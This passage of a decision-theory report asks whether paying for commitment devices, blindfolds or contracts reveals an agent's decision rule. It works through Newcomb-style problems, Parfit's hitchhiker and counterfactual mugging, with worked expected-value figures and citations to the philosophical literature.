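# Paying for commitment devices as evidence of an agent's decision theory

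## Background: decision rules, predictors and dynamic inconsistency

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. A traveller is dying in the desert with no cash. A driver offers a lift into town if the traveller promises to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise in town, but can tell an honest promise from a lie 99% of the time. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) counts death in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000, so the ride is worth far more than its price.

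Once the traveller reaches town, she is safe whether or not she pays, so paying the $1,000 gains her nothing. If she cares only about her own life and money, she may well keep it. But if she can foresee in the desert that she will keep it, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver notices this and leaves her there.

Suppose that somebody else in the desert is selling a bank order that will pay the driver automatically on arrival and that the traveller cannot cancel. She has an excellent reason to buy it if she expects to keep the money once she reaches town, but no reason if she would pay the driver anyway. The bank order is a commitment device, meaning anything that removes or penalises a later option so as to hold an agent to a chosen course. Whether she buys it seems to be evidence about how she makes decisions, but the strength of that evidence depends on which decision rules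 are being compared.

### Four decision rules

A decision rule is the procedure that turns an agent's beliefs and utilities into a choice. Utilities are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, and dollars can stand in for them. The four rules that matter most for the traveller all maximise expected utility. An agent following any of them multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. The rules differ in which probabilities they use. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, points out that two theorists can agree completely about what causes what and what correlates with what, and still use different probabilities, because they disagree about what an agent should suppose when it imagines taking an option.

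Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The agent maximises E[U | x, do(a)], where E is the expected value, U is utility, x is everything the agent has observed so far, and do(a) is an imagined intervention that sets the act to a without changing anything earlier.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent picks the act a that maximizes E[U | x, a], its expected utility given what it has observed, x, and the act itself. It treats the act as one more piece of evidence, not as an intervention. Some refinements of EDT behave more like CDT, so the verdicts below are those of the standard version.

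*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) introduced timeless decision theory (TDT), which treats a decision as the output of a computation that may run in more than one place. The agent chooses as if it were setting that output everywhere the computation is run or predicted. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 when adding 6288 and 1048, though neither affects the other. A TDT agent regards itself and an accurate model of itself as related in the same way.

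All three rules are updateful, meaning the agent judges each choice by its beliefs after updating on everything it has observed. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that was best by its earlier beliefs, whatever it has observed since. A policy specifies what to do in every situation that might arise, so an updateless agent still responds to what it observes, but in the way the policy already specifies. In symbols, it maximises E[U | π] over policies π, without conditioning on x. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gave the first version, which picked an output for one observation at a time.

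Picking whole policies fixed a fault in that version. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, illustrates the fault with a puzzle. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other face, chooses differently. An agent that decides each case separately can get stuck on $10 because it expects the simulation to choose $10. An agent that picks a whole policy takes $20 in both cases.

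For this report, functional decision theory belongs with the updateless rule, because Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend it, say their preferred version also chooses among policies.

### Four problems with predictors

The rules' recommendations rarely differ in ordinary choices. They differ when a predictor is involved, meaning a party who forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. A predictor can be an ordinary person, such as the driver in the desert or a thief who avoids victims likely to carry out a threat of revenge even if they would suffer for it.

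In Newcomb's problem, the oldest of the puzzles, an agent faces a transparent box A and an opaque box B, and may take either B alone or both. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that the agent would take B alone, and nothing otherwise. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has already filled B or left it empty and gone away.

A CDT agent takes both boxes, since its choice can't alter what is in B and taking both adds $1,000. An EDT agent takes only B, because doing so is evidence that B contains $1,000,000. The expected value of taking only B is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. A TDT agent gets the same two figures by supposing that its procedure outputs a given choice and that the predictor's model of that procedure changes to match. An updateless agent also takes only B, because that policy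 has the higher expected value. Updating would make no difference here, since the agent has observed nothing that bears on what is in B.

The transparent version differs only in that the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in B if and only if she forecast that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent looks and sees that both boxes are full.

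A CDT agent again takes both boxes, for the same reason as before. An EDT agent now does too, because it already knows that B is full, so leaving the $1,000 would give it no new evidence about B's contents. The updateless agent leaves the $1,000. Its best policy is to take B alone if B is full and both boxes if B is empty. Before the agent sees the boxes, that policy has an expected value of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for always taking both. The TDT agent also leaves the $1,000, because if its procedure had the output "take both", B would probably have been empty.

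Many philosophers find this perverse. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, and that one-boxers' greater wealth doesn't make them rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the problem is equivalent to the hitchhiker's, where many people feel that one ought to pay. In each case a predictor confers a benefit worth $1,000,000 only on an agent who will later give up $1,000 when doing so no longer seems to achieve anything. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that intuitions differ because the money is vivid in one story and the corpse is vivid in the other. I find the structural equivalence hard to fault, but a committed two-boxer can accept it and conclude that the hitchhiker should keep the cash.

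The hitchhiker values rescue at $1,000,000 and decides whether to pay the driver $1,000 only after she reaches town. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky describes how each kind of agent reasons at that point. The CDT agent refuses because nothing it does in town can put it back in the desert. The EDT agent refuses because it can already see that it is in town, so paying would give it no further good news about being rescued. The TDT agent pays because it would have died if its decision procedure had produced a refusal. The updateless agent pays because paying is part of the best policy, and seeing the town does not change which policy is best. If the driver is right 99% of the time about both travellers who would pay and those who would refuse, and death is valued at zero, a policy of paying has an expected value of $989,010 and a policy of refusing has one of $10,000.

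The remaining case is counterfactual mugging, which Nesov devised in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent had no warning of any of this. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100.

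CDT and EDT agents both refuse, because paying causes only the loss of $100 and is evidence only of being $100 poorer. The TDT agent also refuses, although it pays in town, because the fall of the coin does not depend on what its procedure outputs, as the traveller's arrival does. It can consider how a different output would change Omega's reply on heads, but it has seen tails and so gives heads no weight. Only the updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy that was best before the toss, when paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing was worth nothing.

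Wei Dai shows the mechanism by writing the situation as a short program that calls the agent's decision procedure in two places, once when Omega asks for the money and once inside Omega's prediction. The agent starts with $100. If the procedure returns "give", the agent ends with nothing on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. If it returns a refusal, the agent has $100 either way, so giving is again better by $4,950 on average.

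| Problem, at the moment of choice | CDT | EDT | TDT | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes both boxes | Takes one | Takes one | Takes one |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Takes both boxes | Takes both | Takes one | Takes one |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | Refuses | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

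The bottom row depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent is sure it is not the simulation that Omega runs to make the prediction. An agent that doubted this might pay under CDT or EDT if it cared about the real agent's winnings. The second concerns the updateless agent's earlier beliefs. A reader of Nesov's post proposed a counterpart, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent had earlier expected to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the expected value of paying was $4,950 × (1 − p) and that of refusing was $10,000 × p. An updateless agent would therefore refuse to pay the $100 if p was above about 33%.

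### Where dynamic inconsistency comes from

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when its later choice differs from the one it earlier judged best for that same situation. The traveller is inconsistent if they want, while in the desert, to be someone who pays in town, but then do not pay once they get there. Someone who plans to walk to work but takes the bus when it rains is not inconsistent if they always planned to take the bus on rainy days. Dynamic inconsistency can arise in three ways, which need separate treatment because a commitment device can look equally attractive under each.

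Sometimes the utilities change. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the standard example from behavioural economics, hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward is inversely proportional to the delay. For such a person, $100 in one week is worth the same as $200 in two weeks. If both rewards are delayed by another year, the $200 is worth nearly twice as much as the $100. So the person plans to wait for the larger sum, but chooses the smaller one when it is a day or two away. The same pattern explains why people set an early alarm and then silence it repeatedly in the morning. This involves no predictor and can happen under any of the four decision rules. Exponential discounting, where value falls by the same percentage every week, removes the problem because the passing of time never reverses a ranking.

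New information can make an agent dynamically inconsistent even if its utilities don't change. Before looking into the transparent boxes, an EDT agent wants to leave the $1,000 behind, but once it sees that box B is full, it wants to take everything. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent would pay for a blindfold. It expects to be worse off for looking, even though the information is true and free, because whether the predictor fills box B depends on how the agent would respond to seeing what is inside.

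The remaining source of dynamic inconsistency is a decision rule that evaluates the same act differently at different times, even when the agent's desires have not changed and it has learned nothing about the outcome. CDT does this in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Before the prediction, a CDT agent prefers to be bound to take one box, because being bound causes the predictor to fill B. After the prediction, binding can no longer affect what is in B, so the agent prefers to take both boxes, even though it still cannot see what B contains.

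Counterfactual mugging more cleanly separates the effect of losing causal influence over the prediction from the effect of gaining information. Suppose that Omega bases its prediction on a detailed scan of the agent, taken before anyone sees the coin. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a CDT agent will commit to paying if asked before the scan, because the commitment affects what the scan records. If asked after the scan but before the coin is revealed, it will decline. An EDT agent asked then will still commit, as long as it regards its decision as correlated with the simulation, and will change its mind only when it sees tails. Since both agents refuse to pay after seeing tails, the time at which an agent stops wanting to commit is better evidence of its decision theory than its final refusal.

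Decision theorists disagree about whether dynamic inconsistency is a defect. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had committed. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency as rational because the agent's causal powers differ at the two times, so its choices should differ too. An agent need not be updateless to foresee its own change of mind and plan around it, or to stick to its earlier plan regardless. Both habits affect which commitment devices it will buy.

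A simpler obstacle to inferring a decision rule from a choice is that different combinations of utilities and decision rule can produce the same behaviour. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote to the hitchhiker story that most people would keep their promise out of honesty. A traveller who follows CDT but would feel worse about breaking a promise than about losing $1,000 pays the driver, as does an updateless traveller who feels no shame about breaking promises, and neither needs the bank order.

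## What each decision rule would pay to bind itself

The traveller in the desert has a use for the bank order only if she expects to keep her money once she reaches town. Her willingness to pay for it is the highest price at which she would still buy:

willingness to pay = V(bound) − V(free)

V(bound) is the agent's expected value with the device, and V(free) is its expected value without it. The agent calculates both using its present beliefs and decision rule. V(free) includes a forecast of what the agent will choose when the time comes if it doesn't have the device. The agent does not buy the device if V(bound) is less than or equal to V(free).

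If the driver never misreads anyone, the traveller with the bank order lives and loses $1,000, an outcome worth $999,000 to her. Without the order she dies, an outcome worth $0. She would therefore pay up to $999,000 for the order, even though its only direct effect is to make her hand over $1,000. If the driver is right 99% of the time, she would pay up to $989,010 − $10,000 = $979,010, using the figures from the previous section.

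The traveller's forecast of her own choice matters as much as the payoffs. If she is sure that she will pay the driver anyway, she puts no value on the order, even if she is wrong. If she thinks she is equally likely to pay or refuse, and that the driver can tell which with 99% accuracy, she values remaining unbound at $499,505, halfway between the values of always paying and always refusing. She would then pay up to $489,505 for the order.

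These calculations assume that every dollar is worth the same to the agent, and they ignore how a dying traveller would raise the money. They also exclude agents who expect their beliefs to go wrong, their utilities to change or their resolve to fail. Meacham (2010) excludes the same agents in *Binding and Its Consequences* when he asks whether a decision rule recommends itself.

### Four rules and four problems

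In Newcomb's problem, a seller might offer a contract that holds the agent to taking box B alone. Suppose the offer comes before the prediction, and the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not the agent signs. A CDT agent knows it will take both boxes if it is free to, so V(free) is $11,000. Signing would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, which makes V(bound) $990,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 for the contract.

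For the transparent boxes, the most useful contract makes the agent leave the $1,000 behind only if it sees that B is full. This contract is worth $990,010 − $11,000 = $979,010, the same as the bank order. The two values are equal because each outcome with the boxes pays $1,000 more than the corresponding outcome in the desert.

In counterfactual mugging, the contract obliges the agent to give Omega $100 on tails. Before the toss and before Omega makes its prediction, the contract is worth $4,950 to any agent that would otherwise refuse to pay.

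The table gives each rule's willingness to pay when the offer comes before both the prediction and any observation.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $979,000 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Transparent boxes | $979,010 | $979,010 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $979,010 | $979,010 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $4,950 | $4,950 | Nothing |

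The zeros belong to agents that will do the profitable thing without a contract.

Only a CDT agent pays in the opaque Newcomb problem (top row), so payment there indicates causal reasoning. The agent pays because it will lose its influence over the prediction, which has nothing to do with updating. An observer can learn little about updating from a refusal, since EDT and TDT agents refuse too and both are updateful.

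The lower rows do bear on updating. An EDT agent buys in the transparent-box and hitchhiker problems because it foresees that an observation will turn it against the act it now favours. A TDT agent buys for that reason only in counterfactual mugging, the one problem where an updateless agent differs from all three of the others. A seller who knew that a buyer followed one of these four rules and had the utilities in the table could identify the rule with three offers, one each for the opaque boxes, the transparent boxes and the mugging. An offer for the hitchhiker problem would not help to identify the rule, and the buyer's response could also depend on its honesty.

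V(free) depends on the agent's forecast of its own later choice, so a payment is evidence of the decision rule the agent expects to follow later, which may differ from the rule it uses when it pays. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a buyer who can pay on Monday to keep a seller from offering it a losing deal on Tuesday. A CDT agent pays, and so would an agent that followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT by Tuesday.

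### When the seller makes the offer

A CDT agent values a contract only for what signing it will cause. After the predictor in Newcomb's problem has made its prediction, signing cannot change the probability p that box B is full. An agent bound to take only box B then expects p × $1,000,000, and an agent free to take both boxes expects $1,000 more. The contract is therefore worth −$1,000 whatever p is, and a CDT agent already bound by it would pay up to $1,000 to get out. In counterfactual mugging, a contract signed after Omega's prediction but before the agent sees the coin costs $100 on tails and changes nothing on heads, so a CDT agent values it at −$50.

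Meacham considers the extreme case in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. Any contract offered to the CDT agent then comes too late to affect the prediction, so the agent will turn it down, take both boxes and very probably leave with $1,000.

An EDT agent has a later deadline, which is the moment it sees what is in the boxes. Suppose that the predictor has already prepared the transparent boxes, but a cloth still covers them when the seller offers the contract. To an EDT agent, signing is evidence that it will leave the $1,000 if B is full, and therefore that the predictor foresaw this and filled B. V(bound) is still $990,010 and V(free) is still $11,000, so the contract is worth as much as it was before the prediction. Once the cloth comes off, the contract is worth nothing to the agent, because signing would lose it $1,000 if B is full and change nothing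 if B is empty. Likewise, a TDT agent in counterfactual mugging will sign until it sees tails.

An EDT agent may also never want to be bound. Meacham considers one whose initial beliefs include what is in the boxes, so it never expects one-boxing to make it rich.

The EDT agent makes the late purchase only if the predictor allowed for it. If the predictor forecast the agent's behaviour without considering that a seller might turn up, signing is no evidence about what she put in B. The agent then calculates the same expected values as a CDT agent and declines. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, rule out this possibility in a similar problem by stipulating that the predictor reliably predicts both what the agent will buy and which boxes it will take.

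When the contract is offered after the prediction, neither a CDT agent nor an updateless agent buys it in any of the four problems, so this offer doesn't distinguish them. Two other offers would. A CDT agent would buy the same contract before the prediction and, once bound by it, would pay to be released after the prediction. An updateless agent would do neither, because the contract only requires what it would do anyway.

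### Paying not to know

For an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes, a blindfold would work nearly as well as a contract. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells calculates how much such an agent would pay not to see. In his Viewcomb problem, the predictor has already made its prediction, and the agent can look inside the opaque box for free or pay to choose without looking. An EDT agent reasons that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it finds, and the predictor has probably foreseen this. If it doesn't look, it will take one box. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, looking has an expected value of $101,000 and not looking has an expected value of $900,000, so the agent would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

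A CDT agent in Viewcomb looks. It would not buy a blindfold before the prediction either, because it would still take both boxes while wearing it. Offering both a blindfold and a contract in the transparent problem can therefore distinguish two kinds of buyer. An agent that would buy only the contract is worried about losing its influence over the prediction, as a CDT agent is, while an agent that would buy either is worried about what it will learn.

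As Wells notes, the EDT agent's behaviour conflicts with a theorem of I. J. Good's, which says that it is always rational to gather more evidence before making a decision if doing so costs next to nothing. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) traces the conflict to the probabilities that EDT uses. In its example, Mary can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a box that holds $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected her to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. Before she looks inside, EDT values taking the opaque box alone at 0.9 × $10 = $9 and taking both at 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. If she looks and finds $10, the opaque box alone is worth $10 and both are worth $11. If she finds nothing, the values are $0 and $1. EDT therefore values taking both at $7 less than taking the opaque box alone before she looks, but at $1 more afterwards, whatever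 she sees.

Suppose Mary initially thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. She now values taking the opaque box alone at $9 and taking both at $2, but the values she will calculate after looking average $5 and $6. Her present values depend on how likely the box is to be full given each choice, which is 90% if she takes it alone. Once she looks, she will be certain that the box is full or certain that it is empty, and her later probability that it is full averages 50%. Causal decision theory uses the unconditional probability both before and after she looks, so its present values already equal the average of its later ones.

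Arntzenius thinks that a rational agent should satisfy a principle he calls Weak Desire Reflection, which says that an agent that changes only by learning things should want now what it expects, on average, to want later. He compares the later self to a friend with the same starting beliefs and utilities who has found something out but may only give advice. A sensible person would take the friend's advice, but an EDT agent facing the boxes in Newcomb's problem would pay the friend to keep quiet.

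A CDT agent satisfies the principle in Newcomb's problem but would still pay to bind itself there, so the principle covers only one of the two faults that a contract can fix.

#### The Yankees and the Red Sox

In the transparent problem, the predictor rewards agents for being disposed to leave money behind. Arntzenius also gives an example in which the predictor offers no rewards and only announces results. Mary is betting on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win it.

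If she isn't told whether she will win her bet, she would bet on the Yankees, which is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game, against −$0.70 for the Red Sox. If she follows EDT and hears that she will win, she picks the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays only $1. If she hears that she will lose, she also picks the Red Sox, because a losing bet on them costs $1 instead of $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of $0.70 a game. She can predict this, so earplugs would be worth $0.70 − (−$0.70) = $1.40 a game to her, or $14 over the ten games in Meacham's version of the story. A contract binding her to bet on the Yankees would be worth the same.

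An updateless agent would pay nothing for earplugs. It could not gain by letting its bet depend on the forecast, because doing so would sometimes make a true forecast impossible. For example, if an agent backs the Yankees on hearing "win" and the Red Sox on hearing "lose", the predictor cannot make a true forecast when the Red Sox are going to win. The remaining policies are always backing the Yankees and always backing the Red Sox, and the first is better by $1.40.

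Arntzenius has a CDT agent ignore the forecast and bet on the Yankees, but he adds in a footnote that the agent must have no opinion about which bet it will place. The condition matters because an agent that was sure it would back the Yankees, and then heard that it would lose, could infer that the Red Sox were going to win and would want to switch. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*, argue that the whole example is subtly incoherent, and Wells also regards Arntzenius's argument as unsound. The EDT agent's arithmetic still holds, since the agent evaluates each bet on the supposition that it places that bet and needs no forecast of its own behaviour. But if Ahmed and Price are right, the $1.40 price of earplugs is calculated for a game that nobody could run.

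#### A coin and a light

Wells offers a stronger example, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which a fair coin decides what is in a box before any prediction is made. On heads the box contains a cheque for $6,000, and on tails an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and gets the same box either way. A predictor forecasts which the agent will do and then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and she expects the agent to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and she expects the agent to pay. In the remaining cases another coin decides. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

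Suppose that the predictor is perfect and an EDT agent sees the light on. If the agent pays for the box, the predictor must have expected that, and the light can then be on only if the box holds the cheque. Paying therefore means a sure gain of $3,000. Taking the box for nothing leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice, for an expected gain of about $2,667, so the agent pays. If the light is off, the agent also pays, because paying means an expected loss of about $3,667 and not paying means a sure loss of $4,000. An agent that looks will spend $3,000 for a box it could take for nothing, whatever it sees, and will lose an average of $2,000. An agent that does not look takes the box for nothing and gains an average of $1,000. By the formula, not seeing the light is worth $3,000 to an EDT agent, so it pays the $2,000 fee.

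In the coin-toss case, an EDT agent loses an average of $1,000 after paying the fee, while a CDT agent looks, takes the box without paying and gains an average of $1,000. In Viewcomb, EDT agents end up richer than CDT agents even after paying. Wells regards only the coin-toss case as evidence against EDT, because there the predictor does not influence what the box contains and every agent has the same chance of the cheque.

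In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) replies that Wells has not described a decision problem in which his claim holds. He constructs four problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. According to Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, part of Ahmed's complaint is that the two agents start in different situations, since one knows that it will later follow EDT and the other knows that it will later follow CDT. Weatherson doubts that this complaint is fair, because agents in the ordinary Newcomb problem differ in the same way and defenders of EDT are happy to compare their winnings there. He adds that a CDT agent would pay Wells's fee if it thought it was about to become an EDT agent. Ahmed's complaint doesn't dispute the payment itself, which is what matters for diagnosing an agent's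 decision rule.

#### Ignorance with nothing left to decide

An EDT agent may pay to avoid information even when it has no later choice to protect. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine a prisoner, John, whose captors have privately tossed a fair coin. They will torture him if it landed tails and free him if it landed heads. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 90% likely to be green if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to show red in any later round. After each round his captors erase his memory of it. He is sure that he will do the same thing every time he sees red.

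When John sees a red light, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails if he doesn't pay. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged in the first, and he may have seen green before. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that he should then be between 50% and 90% confident that he faces torture. An EDT agent pays the dollar because paying is evidence against torture. CDT and functional decision theory agents keep the dollar because paying has no effect on the coin.

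The argument depends on a disputed view of how to update after memory loss, and Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one rival view the payment brings no better news. If they are right, though, paying for ignorance is weaker evidence of a wish to be bound than paying for a contract. They contrast John's case with a problem much like Viewcomb, in which the agent spends $1 to stop its later self from taking both boxes and would have preferred to bind itself outright. John spends his dollar even though he has no later self to restrain. Anyone who used blindfolds to test for commitment would therefore need to know whether the agent also buys them when it has nothing left to decide.

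### Does wanting to be bound count against a rule?

So far, this report has treated willingness to pay as a description of how an agent decides. Many decision theorists also count it against the agent's decision rule, since an agent that would pay to escape its own rule seems to have chosen a poor one. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne reject this criticism. Meacham presents their argument with an example that doesn't involve a predictor.

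Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (half the apple, then a quarter, and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. She believes that taking one piece has no bearing on whether she takes any other. A single piece cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so she is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the rest. She therefore takes them all and ends up with a utility of −9. CDT and EDT agents both take every piece, and both can predict beforehand that they will.

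If Eve could bind herself at the start to take the first hundred pieces and no more, she would keep Eden and nearly all of the apple. By the formula, she would give almost 10 units for this ability. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the ability to bind oneself is very useful, and that lacking it is a misfortune, not a failure of reason. Meacham generalizes this as the Binding Principle: if a decision rule has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the rule. He reports that the three confirmed this reading of their position.

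Binding here means having an extra option, such as a contract to sign. Meacham distinguishes it from willpower, the capacity to make a plan and always carry it through. Willpower would not help an agent that always followed CDT or EDT, because the agent could carry out a plan only if each step was still the best option under its rule when the time came.

Meacham shows that adopting the Binding Principle to protect both CDT and EDT ends up favoring EDT. Defenders of EDT ask CDT agents why they aren't rich, given that one-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000,000. Defenders of CDT answer with cases in which EDT agents also lose out, such as the transparent boxes and the baseball bets. Those answers fail under the principle, because an EDT agent that could bind itself before looking or listening would do well in both cases. But the complaint against CDT still holds, because a CDT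 agent that can bind itself still leaves with only $1,000 if the prediction was made before it was born.

That is awkward for CDT's defenders, but it does not show that the principle is false. Meacham's direct argument is that a problem in which the agent can sign a contract is different from one in which it can't. If a rule leads Eve out of Eden, showing that it would have served her well in a different problem does not defend it. He compares the principle with a similar defence of CDT in the story of a man who must choose between two cities, knowing that Death has predicted his choice and is waiting in whichever one he picks. Whichever city the man settles on, CDT rates the other higher. Some defenders reply that this trouble disappears if he can let a coin decide. It does, but a coin that Death cannot predict would give him a 50% chance of living, and the man in the original story has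 almost none, so the reply doesn't make CDT's advice to a man without a coin any better.

A more modest principle is easier to accept, namely that it is unfair to hold a bad result against a particular rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. Meacham agrees but thinks this does not excuse CDT or EDT, because some rules do avoid these results without binding. He constructs one such rule, called cohesive decision theory. An agent following it picks the complete strategy with the highest expected utility by its initial beliefs and utilities, then does whatever that strategy prescribes for its present situation. The agent therefore does what it would once have wanted to bind itself to do. The rule is closely related to the updateless one, and it permits Eve to stop.

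The existence of such a rule is the strongest part of Meacham's case, because it lets him compare rules that face the same luck instead of just complaining about Eve's bad luck. It does not settle the argument, because a causal decision theorist can accept that cohesive agents fare better and deny that faring better is the measure of rationality, as two-boxers have always done. Meacham allows that CDT or EDT may still be the best rule overall, with the wish to be bound as one consideration against it.

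He also admits that cohesive decision theory has counterintuitive results. In one example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. Her best available strategy is to go and stay sober, so under the rule she should go. She would also refuse to pay a friend to come along and keep her from drinking, since going alone and staying sober is just as good and costs less. Her refusal would look the same as that of someone who could be trusted to go alone.

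## Why an updateless agent has nothing to buy

An updateless traveller in the desert follows the policy that is best by her earlier beliefs, which is to pay the driver on arrival. By those beliefs, the policy is worth $989,010. She would follow it with or without the bank order, so V(free) and V(bound) are both $989,010. The difference is zero, so buying the order for $1 would leave her $1 poorer.

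An updateless agent already follows the best policy open to her, so a device that held her to a different policy could not increase the value she gets. V(bound) therefore never exceeds V(free).

If the seller gives the order away, a CDT traveller will take it, and an updateless traveller, who is indifferent, might take it too. An observer therefore can't tell which kind of traveller someone is from seeing them accept a free order. Even a small price separates the two, because the CDT traveller still buys and the updateless traveller now has a reason to refuse.

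In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove a general result of this kind for agents that can modify themselves. A robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron so that it will later act in a certain way. It could instead pretend to solder, so convincingly that no onlooker could tell, and later choose to act that way freely. If the world responds only to the robot's outward behaviour, the two policies have the same expected utility. An updateless robot that chooses among whole policies therefore never strictly prefers one that includes rewiring.

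The theorem compares real soldering with sham soldering, so by itself it shows only that the robot is indifferent between them. If the robot has to pay for the soldering iron, it does better to do neither, unless someone rewards it for soldering or pretending to.

### What the argument assumes

The main assumption Demski and colleagues make, which they call fairness, is that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it decides. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because otherwise a predictor could fine every agent that didn't modify itself. Even an updateless traveller would have a reason to buy a bank order if the driver trusted bank orders but not the traveller's face.

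The agent must also be able to coordinate with itself. Wei Dai's first updateless rule, which picks one response at a time, can fail at this. In the puzzle, an agent using that rule settles for $10 because it expects its simulation to choose $10. It would pay up to $10 for a device that made it choose $20 whichever face of the coin it saw, but an agent that picks whole policies would pay nothing.

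Demski and colleagues also prove a no-demand result for the one-response-at-a-time rule, but they have to assume that these coordination failures don't occur. In their most realistic version, the agent must know that the same rule will make its later choice, but not what that choice will be. It must still value the choice as accurately as if it knew. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

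Whether an EDT agent would build an updateless successor can also depend on correlations. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines Alice and Bob each building a successor for a game in which either successor can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can build one that always keeps its dollar or one that follows an updateless version of EDT. She thinks Bob is equally likely to build either kind, and that two updateless successors would almost certainly act alike. Her updateless successor would send the money because it would value sending at 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice, who follows EDT, believes that her choice of successor is no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do. She therefore expects sending the money to lose $1 and gain nothing, so she builds the successor that keeps its dollar.

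The same thing could happen between an updateless agent and its later self. If the later act is evidence about other agents and the earlier act of binding isn't, the agent may want to stop its later self from cooperating with them. Demski and colleagues rule this out by assuming that self-modifying to force a later act is worth exactly as much as harmlessly imitating the modification and then doing the act. That seems reasonable for a traveller an hour from town, but much less obviously so for a person programming a machine that will act a thousand years later. The machine's choices may resemble those of other advanced machines more than the programmer's.

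Finally, the agent has to be confident that it will comply. Suppose the updateless traveller thinks there is a 1% chance that she will lapse and keep the money, and that the driver predicts what she will do with the usual 99% accuracy. Staying free is then worth 0.99 × $989,010 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $979,219.90, which makes the bank order worth $9,790.10. Each further percentage point of doubt adds the same amount. A payment of $5,000 is therefore weak evidence that she is updateful, since slight self-doubt would explain it. Self-doubt is a much less plausible explanation for a payment of $900,000, because she would have to think she had about a 92% chance of lapsing.

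### An agent that has already rewritten itself

An agent that starts with CDT can also reach zero demand for commitment devices by fixing the problem once. Yudkowsky claimed in 2010 that causal and evidential agents, given the option, would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. Newcomb's problem illustrates why they would, and where the imitation stops.

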